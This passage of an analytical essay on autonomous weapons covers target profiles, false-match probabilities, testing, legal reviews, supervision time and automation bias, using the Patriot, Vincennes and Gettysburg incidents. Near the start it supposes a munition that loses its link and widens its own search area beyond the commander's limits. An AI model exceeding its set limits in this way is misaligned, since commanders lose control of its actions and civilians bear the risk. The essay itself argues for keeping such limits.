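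Hepworth and colleagues also deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. But many people can contribute to a strike without any one of them deserving the blame for it, as the case of the careless programmers and the untrained commander shows. Command also does not suit every machine. Hepworth and colleagues say that a robot needs enough autonomy to interpret a commander's intent, but the example munition can only compare signals. They admit that even a capable machine cannot return a commander's trust, although mutual trust is one of the principles of mission command.

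Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional rescue as their illustration. A commander sends an unmanned ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour. The commander later approves. They present this as initiative one would want from a human subordinate, and in a rescue it probably is. But if a munition lost its link and extended its own search area because the commander's general intention seemed clear, it would discard the limits by which the commander had controlled it.

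## Setting a weapon's limits before launch, and why its behaviour can still surprise

A commander who cannot choose the target can still set the mission limits: which types of target the weapon may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times. The example munition may attack one type of radar within an area of 50 km² for 30 minutes. It can attack only once because it destroys itself when it strikes.

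The weapon can keep to most of these limits with a clock, a position fix and a counter. Limits on area and duration restrict what it can come across. The ICRC points out that the facts behind a commander's legal judgement are more likely to change in a larger area, over a longer time and in busier surroundings. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if another setting is wrong. It also affects how much the commander must judge beforehand, because in the ICRC's view every strike must be lawful. The commander may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one concerted attack, such as a volley of loitering munitions against the radars of a single air-defence system.

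The type of target is harder to set, because somebody has to translate it into something that a sensor can measure.

### From an intention to a target profile

Article 36 describes a gunner as applying force to a "where and when", and a weapon that relies on its own sensors as applying it to a "what". The "what" is defined by the target profile, which is the set of conditions, mostly sensor readings, under which the weapon attacks.

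Mines have the simplest profiles. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers but senses only pressure, so its profile might be "more than 10 kg". Children, farmers and cattle fit it too. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg ignores most people on foot but cannot tell a tank from a tractor. At the other extreme, a weapon programmed with the sound of one particular warship will encounter little else that matches.

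For the example munition, the translation takes several steps:

- The commander wants to stop an air-defence battery from shooting at aircraft.
- Planners turn this into a type of target, the radar that such batteries use. The instruction no longer specifies which battery, or whose. It would cover a radar of the same type that an ally had captured.
- Engineers turn the type into a range of frequencies and pulse patterns. Any other radar with similar signals now qualifies.
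- Real signals are noisy, so the engineers allow a margin around the stored values, and a few more emitters fall inside it.

Article 36 (2019) calls the measurable features that a weapon's sensors detect "proxy indicators" of the intended target. Wiener's warning that the purpose put into a machine may not be the one we want applies at each step, and better engineering solves only part of the problem. If engineers narrow the range of signals that count as a match, the munition will miss some real targets whose signals fall just outside it.

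The choice of target matters as much as the sensor. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature, which seldom changes between launch and strike. A utility truck qualifies only while soldiers are using it, and the ICRC notes that it has the same shape as the trucks civilians use to flee. A merchant ship, by contrast, is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a military submarine. In August 2026 the ICRC therefore urged states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, and renewed its call for a ban on those that target people.

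### What the profile leaves out

People are difficult to describe in a profile because their legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who surrender, or who are left defenceless by wounds, are protected from attack. But the law prescribes no single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. A human observer could also get this wrong, but could use the rest of the scene to judge.

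At scale, such errors could also break IHL's ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). The ICRC thinks a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might in effect deny quarter, whatever its commander intended. An ICRC working paper (2026) adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

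The example munition has a profile for a radar, which does not include the crew in the truck. The crew can still stop the attack by switching off the radar. The international lawyer Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting. The crew have this option only because the weapon happens to home on the radar's signal.

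A clinic next to the radar has no such protection. The radar fits the profile and is a lawful type of target, so the munition makes no recognition error when it dives, but it does not detect the clinic. The commander has to judge proportionality for the place the munition strikes, without knowing at launch where that will be. Planners can exclude only the clinics on their map, so one that opened in a school that morning would still be at risk.

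One proposed remedy is to add a second profile of things that should prevent an attack, such as ambulances. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because the weapon would protect only those civilians who matched a stored description. Fighters would also learn that a red cross on the roof stops certain weapons, which would weaken the protection the emblem gives. These are good reasons not to rely on a second profile, but they don't show that adding one would make matters worse. A munition that recognises half of all ambulances is still safer than one that recognises none, as long as the commander doesn't take more risks because of it.

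### The chance of a false match

Suppose the crew keep their radar switched off, and the army sends a version of the example munition that searches for the truck with a camera. On average, each square kilometre contains four objects that the software could mistake for the truck, mainly lorries of a similar build. Each has a 0.5% chance of causing a false match. These invented figures show how the risk grows with the area searched.

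The 50 km² area contains 200 look-alikes. The software correctly rejects each one 99.5% of the time, so the chance that it rejects all of them is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one false match is therefore about 63%. In a 5 km² area, with only 20 look-alikes, that chance falls to about 10%.

In general, if η is the number of look-alikes per km², *p* the chance of a false match for each and *A* the area, then

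P(at least one false match) ≈ 1 − e^(−η*p*A)

The model comes from research on munitions of this kind. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) combines η and *p* into a single "false target attack rate", which is 0.02 per km² in the example. For a search of 50 km² for one target, Jacques finds that the chance of success drops rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01 per km². A munition that has dived on a lorry can't go on to find the radar, so military planners have their own reasons to care about false matches.

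The 63% assumes that the munition searches the whole area without meeting the true target first. If it does meet the right truck, it dives and the search is over. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, give the formula for this case. If exactly one true target is somewhere in the area, and the software always recognises it, the chance that the munition attacks a wrong object is

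P(wrong attack) = 1 − (1 − e^(−η*p*A)) / (η*p*A)

For 50 km² this comes to 37%, and the munition hits the right truck in the other 63% of cases. (That this is the same 63% as before is a coincidence, which arises because the expected number of false matches is exactly one.)

| Area | Search time | Look-alikes | At least one false match, if the truck is not there | Wrong attack, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
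| 50 km² | 30 minutes | 200 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 km² | 12 minutes | 80 | 33% | 18% |
| 5 km² | 3 minutes | 20 | 10% | 5% |

A smaller search area is safer, but it makes a strike more likely to hit the right target only if the commander has reason to think the target is there. If the truck could be anywhere in the 50 km² and the commander limits the search to an arbitrary tenth of that, the munition has a 9.5% chance of hitting the truck and a 9% chance of hitting something else. The odds that a strike hits the truck are then about even, compared with 63 to 37 for the whole area. If a scout has seen the truck enter those 5 km², the odds are 95 to 5.

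The commander can also make the software stricter. In an example by Kish and colleagues, a munition passes an average of 25 false targets during its search. With the setting that finds the target most often, it attacks the true target 54% of the time and a false one 32% of the time. If the planner caps false attacks at 20%, the munition still attacks the true target 48% of the time under the best setting, but it ends its search without attacking anything about twice as often. This trade-off looks good for civilians, but the model does not determine where the cap should be.

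### When the errors are not independent

The calculation also treats each look-alike as a separate throw of the dice, spread evenly over the map. Neither is realistic.

Terrain changes the rate even when the software stays the same. Jacques compares a search for a missile launcher in the desert with one for a command van around a highway intersection, where far more vehicles could be mistaken for the target. If the intersection and its car parks hold 40 similar lorries per km², a 5 km² search there covers 200 look-alikes, as many as the original 50 km². A rule that limits only the area would not distinguish between the two 5 km² searches.

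Errors also come in clusters. Suppose that the software makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth the light is unusual and it wrongly matches half the lorries it scans. Its average error rate is still 0.5%. The chance of a false match on a randomly chosen day is only about 1%, much lower than 63%. On the bad day, however, 100 of the 200 lorries match, and the munition is almost certain to find one. A commander who launches twenty munitions that day will probably destroy twenty wrong lorries, if there are enough of them, and could not have predicted this from the average error rate.

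A second munition is an unreliable safeguard against the errors of the first. Jacques notes that munitions flying the same path in the same direction tend to make the same mistakes, and recommends sending them along offset paths and from different directions. This helps if the error comes from the viewing angle, but does little if every munition runs the same software and that software has learned to misidentify lorries.

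### Recognition learned from examples

Engineers can write down the profile of a radar signal and compare it with the signals of known civilian radars. Describing how a truck looks from every side, in mud or under a net, is much harder. Developers therefore train software on pictures of trucks until it can classify new pictures. The Israeli company Rafael has built such recognition into its SPICE-250 guided bomb. Sari observes that this kind of software classifies objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two sets of features correlate.

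A weapon's behaviour can still surprise its operators when conditions differ from those in training. A model that has only seen tanks among trees may have learned to recognise the trees, much as a program that sorted wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Broader training doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of their scenarios, developers train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment that improves its test results fits it more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics may get worse without anybody noticing. These scenarios are illustrations, without measured error rates for any fielded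 weapon, but the mechanism is well known from civilian AI.

A modest decline in accuracy can make a false match much more likely across a search area. If the chance of a false match for each look-alike rises from 0.5% to 2% in unfamiliar terrain, the software still rejects 98 look-alikes out of 100. But the chance of at least one false match rises from 10% to 33% in a 5 km² area, and from 63% to 98% in a 50 km² area.

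Such errors are also hard to foresee. A commander can guess that a profile based on engine heat will pick up buses. But according to Article 36, learned software may confuse a target with objects that look nothing like it to a human. The commander then doesn't know which objects to keep out of the area, which weakens the other mission limits too.

### What testing can prove

Testers can measure the error rate instead of reasoning about it. Suppose they show the software *n* objects that are not targets, and it rejects them all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out any *p* that would have made the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives

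*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Sixty trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 trials without an error, or about 950 if one error occurs.

Even 600 clean trials would not reassure the commander in the example much, because they are compatible with an error rate just under 0.5%, the rate that produced the 63%. To show that the chance of a false match in the whole 50 km² is below 10%, testers would have to show an error rate of about 0.05% or less, which takes some 5,700 clean trials.

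These figures hold only for the conditions of the test. Six hundred pictures of one lorry on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 600. If the software might behave differently in snow, at dusk or in smoke, it needs 600 trials in each of those conditions. The choice of test objects also matters. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that recognises vehicles by the heat of their engines. If its makers tested it only on armoured vehicles, they could truthfully report that it recognised every one, and the commander might wrongly conclude that it attacks nothing else.

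Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but the results depend on how well it reproduces the features the software responds to, and with learned recognition testers may not know what those features are. Wartime conditions are also the hardest to reproduce, even without an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. These problems favour using learned recognition first in places that testers can reproduce, such as the open sea. They also favour a plain radar library over a camera where either would work, because engineers can inspect the library directly.

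### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, but a continually learning system keeps adjusting itself with new data after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains why this undermines certification, which establishes that a system met certain requirements under certain conditions at one point in time. The 600 clean trials in the calculation above tested the software before it changed itself. The new version may well be better, but nobody has shown this because it has not been through any trials.

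The loss is worse if the weapon learns during an attack, because the commander approved the launch based on one profile and the weapon then applies another. The ICRC concludes that weapons whose functioning can change in this way would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, because the user can't direct them at a specific military objective. This conclusion is somewhat broader than the reasoning supports. A weapon that merely adjusted its camera to failing light would also be changing its functioning, but its user could still predict what it would attack. The objection fully applies when learning can change which objects match the profile.

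Article 36 argues that a review that approves any future profile has not reviewed the profile. It therefore rejects the argument, which a manufacturer might make, that a weapon has not really changed if the certifiers knew it would learn and approved it on that basis. An army can still collect data in the field, train a new version at home, test it and then install it. This takes longer than letting the weapon learn in the field, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage in the meantime. There is little evidence so far that armies have accepted weapons that learn in the field. Homeland Security Newswire relays reports of drones in Ukraine that attacked without a human in the loop in 2026, but adds that their software was not adapting itself to battlefield data.

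### The legal review of new weapons

Certification is partly a legal duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers these reviews important for states outside the protocol as well, and says a state must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon works. For an autonomous weapon, that includes a change in how its software selects targets.

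A review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. Reviewers might approve the camera version of the munition for deserts and reject it for towns. They cannot approve a particular launch, because an attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon is not. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger it. The review helps that commander only if its findings are supplied with the weapon, including the error rates, the test conditions and the objects the weapon is known to misidentify. The ICRC compares using a weapon to "blind firing" if even its reviewers can't understand and predict what it will do.

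Another weakness of reviews is that each state conducts its own, so one may approve a weapon that another would reject. Article 36 adds that reviewers apply only existing law, which has no explicit rule on some weapons, such as those that develop their own target profiles. A lenient reviewer could therefore approve such a weapon, though a strict one could still reject it under the general ban on indiscriminate weapons.

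### Can a machine verify a target?

These procedures reflect a dispute about whether a weapon can select its own targets and still comply with IHL. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In the ICRC's view, only humans may make this judgement, so they must make it before activating the weapon, for every strike it might carry out anywhere in the area and at any time during the mission.

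Sari replies that nobody can complete the verification at launch, because the duty concerns the specific object that the weapon will hit, and there isn't one yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. International courts have also looked at the specific target. The tribunal that tried Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town did not accept the bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, and asked what evidence there was about the place that the guns had hit.

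Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit fits that classification. With Harpy, humans classify the targets before launch by deciding which radars are hostile. The weapon does the confirmation and part of the information gathering and assessment. If the law reserved all four tasks for humans, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, which the ICRC does not claim.

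In Sari's reading, the law does not reserve targeting judgements for humans. It requires people to verify targets but does not specify which instruments they must use. It also requires them to treat doubtful objects as civilian, and a weapon can meet this requirement by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Other things being equal, humans must still do the checking where this is feasible and they would do it better, unless the delay would lose nearly all the military advantage and the machine is reliable enough.

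The ICRC's position is more workable than Sari allows when the mission limits are tight. If enemy radars are the only things in a patch of desert that could trigger the munition, the commander has in effect verified every possible target in advance. This becomes less true as the number of lorries in the area rises. The weakness of Sari's alternative is that it relies on the software's confidence level. Software can report 99% confidence and be wrong much more often than once in a hundred, especially in terrain it was not trained for. The confidence threshold therefore needs the same testing as the target profile, under the same conditions, before using it can count as respecting the rule on doubt.

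The clinic is a harder problem for both. Sari argues that proportionality can't be assessed until the weapon has picked a target, and sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a human, who decides. This is slow.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot do so.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects something civilian nearby. It then misses many lawful targets, and it can only break off for what it is able to detect.

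### More discriminating than which weapon?

A well-limited autonomous weapon may still be better for civilians than older arms. Even Article 36 lists, among the perceived military advantages of target profiles, that they allow some weapons to strike more precisely or with less force. An old naval contact mine explodes against any hull, while one that responds to the sound of a particular class of warship lets a ferry pass. Shelling the places where a hidden radar might be would endanger far more people than using one munition that attacks one object.

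States wrote a version of this argument into the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter explosive charges over an area. The ban excludes weapons with fewer than ten charges if each charge detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The treaty thus permits these weapons because they combine a sensor with limits on how many attacks they can make and how long they stay active.

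The history of landmines is less encouraging. In 1996 states tightened the rules on mines, requiring fencing, monitoring and a limited working life. For mines triggered by people, these limits on place and time did not make up for a target profile that any passer-by could match. The following year, most of the states agreed to ban those mines outright, but they left anti-vehicle mines legal.

The case for an autonomous weapon also depends on the alternative. Using a munition with a 5% chance of hitting the wrong lorry seems careful compared with firing a barrage, but may seem reckless compared with using a drone whose operator can look at the lorry before deciding. The ICRC notes that the duty of precaution may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a human intervene, if doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

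## Supervising a weapon in the time available

A human who can stop a weapon protects civilians only if the stop comes before the impact. Supervision therefore has to fit five steps into the time available. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and give the command, and then the command has to take effect. Control exists only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) < *T*

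where *T* is the time between the first sign of the problem and the impact.

Suppose the example munition reports a match from 2 km away and heads for it. At 100 km/h it arrives in 72 seconds. The operator takes 10 seconds to turn to the right screen, 25 to see that the emitter stands at an airport, 10 to decide and 5 to send the abort command, and the munition takes another 5 to pull away. These invented figures add up to 55 seconds, which leaves 17 to spare. But if the problem is a bus that stops beside the radar 40 seconds before impact, *T* is only 40 seconds, and a response that still takes 55 seconds is 15 seconds too late.

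A comfortable average can hide many failures. If the total varies around 55 seconds along a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 13% of the aborts come too late. Sharing an operator has a similar effect. Imagine one operator watching ten of these munitions, each of which reports one match at a random moment in the half hour. Each report keeps the operator busy for 50 seconds, and a new one can wait for only 17. A report is therefore in trouble if any of the other nine munitions reported in the 33 seconds before it, and the chance of that is

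1 − (1 − 33/1800)⁹ ≈ 15%

even if the operator never slows down or makes a mistake.

The default determines what happens when time runs out. A munition that needs approval flies on and the commander loses a target, while one that attacks unless somebody objects goes ahead and strikes. For an offensive weapon, waiting usually does much less harm than a wrong strike. For a ship under missile attack, waiting can kill the crew, which is the main argument for letting Phalanx fire unless someone stops it.

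Legal proposals rarely specify a length of time. The chair of the Geneva expert group asked in April 2026 that states be able to deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* lists other wordings, from "sufficient time for deliberation" to direct control "at all times", and favours the stricter ones. The strictest would rule out most missile defence. A fixed number of seconds would suit few weapons, but testers could time real crews on the five steps and compare the result with *T* for each weapon.

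### Two Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is a mobile American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is much more for the software to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode, and after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

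During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March (already the 23rd in local time). A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The crew also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers with a code. When the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit, the crew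 fired.

The crew knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was working without its own links to headquarters. In the British account, the crew launched the missile.

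Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole warning time and the part left for the final decision. The difference matters because the crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery what it saw in a minute, but not in ten seconds. British investigators thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according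 to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

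Central Command described the event differently, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In its version, two batteries and their command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The versions conflict over whether anyone meant to fire. In either case, the agreement between the stations was weak evidence, because stations that share a source of error can't check one another. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks between them.

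### What the investigators found, and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defences shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which there were nine hostile missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage.

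Those figures show how a system can be very accurate and still dangerous to trust. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But American batteries made only 11 engagements, so the two friendly aircraft were 18% of everything they fired at. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew told only that the software classified 9,999 of every 10,000 sorties correctly would have little reason to hesitate before firing.

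Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for a study of why crews had not been more vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the study, found that developers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether humans could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn this in training, which consisted mostly of rote drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

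An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Ding places more of the blame on procurement. Raytheon, the manufacturer, developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changing the design was expensive. This explanation fits the IFF problem, which everybody knew about but nobody fixed. It fits the false missile track less well, because even early trials with soldiers might not have placed several radars close together around the same aircraft.

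After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, first responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That put a human in charge, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile would often have landed before permission arrived. The rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation and safe areas for friendly aircraft.

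The Army later accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. It changed the software, tried out a coordination centre with a larger team, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The results disappointed Hawley. When the Army tested the new arrangement in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred when a test departed from its script.

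British investigators recommended further research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander-in-chief who reviewed their findings added two recommendations, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Neither measure depends on how well anybody performs in the last minute. If the Tornado's crew had known that their transponder wasn't working, they could have followed the procedure for returning without one.

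### Accurate data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that can track many aircraft at once and automate much of an engagement. Its data were accurate and showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member told the captain that it was descending, as an attacker might, and three others believed the same.

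The captain had a little under five minutes to decide whether to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield shared with the military, was flying towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. An operator had picked up a military IFF code and announced an F-14 fighter. The operator had to move the query area by hand to follow the target but had left it on the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the crew continued to identify it as an F-14.

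The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that the altitude error had decided whether the captain fired. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire, when the captain already had several reasons to suspect an attack. The chairman considered the captain's decision reasonable and mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He was judging an officer of his own military, but the timing does suggest that the crew interpreted the altitude in light of a threat they already believed in.

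Ding objects to the idea that Aegis worked and only the humans failed. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different times in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which made Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator that would do this for them. Even the chairman, who cleared Aegis of any fault, wanted it to display "ascending" or "descending". Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and transferred the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, though nobody has proved this. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen data for the wrong aircraft, which really was descending.

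The Vincennes crew had several times as much time as the Patriot crews but lost it trying to understand the situation. More automation might not have saved the airliner either, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

A failure at the next step occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected in time, and the other passed just behind a second aircraft. The ship's crew wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that their data link and IFF were working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches had taken place within about a minute,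 so an order that late could only have prevented further launches.

People can agree on a wrong target without any software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all indicated that the target was the enemy. He authorised the shot, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that a human should still decide in close combat. The story supports his first claim better than his second, because human judgement failed.

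### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of supervising automated industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider humans unreliable, but they still rely on a human to check that the machine works and to do whatever they could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. They also lose skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when the machine fails. And if the designers installed a computer because it weighs more information, faster, than a person can, the operator has no good way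 of checking its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

A more reliable machine may need better-trained operators. If the machine fails once a year, they get almost no practice in handling failures, and the failures they do meet will be unusual. Simulators help them prepare for faults that somebody has foreseen. Hawley reached the same conclusion about Patriot, and considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew to be in effect fully autonomous, regardless of how its manual describes it.

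Automation is still sometimes necessary. Hawley accepts that a salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm anyone who tried to approve each shot, and notes that operators can also trust a machine too little and interfere when it is right. Supervision is difficult when a machine works well enough that people stop paying attention but still makes mistakes they need to catch.

### Experiments on automation bias

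Automation bias is Sharkey's reason for rejecting weapons that only ask a human for approval. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's bad advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges that were always correct. Half of the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of those events. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though they had been told that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

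Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that a machine's consistency also affects how well people supervise it. In their experiment, people steered and managed fuel in a simulator while software watched the engines for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. People performed well when monitoring was their only task. An operator who supervises one weapon in a quiet room may therefore do much better than a captain who is fighting gunboats at the same time.

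Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They gave a first answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experimenters also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

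In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on an AI system could therefore make soldiers worse supervisors than no course at all. This inference needs some caution, because the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than training them.

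In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 550 people play the operator of an armed drone across two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the images again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. It is sensible to consult a second opinion when unsure, but these participants had no evidence that the robot's was reliable.

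These experiments make it unsafe to assume that a human check removes most of a machine's errors, though none of them measures how often a trained crew would approve a wrong strike. Suppose the camera version of the munition picks a wrong lorry in 5% of its requests for approval. An operator who catches nine wrong lorries in ten reduces this to 0.5%, while one who catches a third of them leaves it above 3%. An army can measure how often its operators catch errors by planting known ones in exercises.

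The public still wants human control. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed another 9,000 people in nine countries and found that support for military AI fell as automation rose. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey measured approval, and the same people might well defer to the machine if they had to supervise it.

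### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support software is not an autonomous weapon, but it can leave people just as little time for checking if it proposes targets faster than they can examine them.

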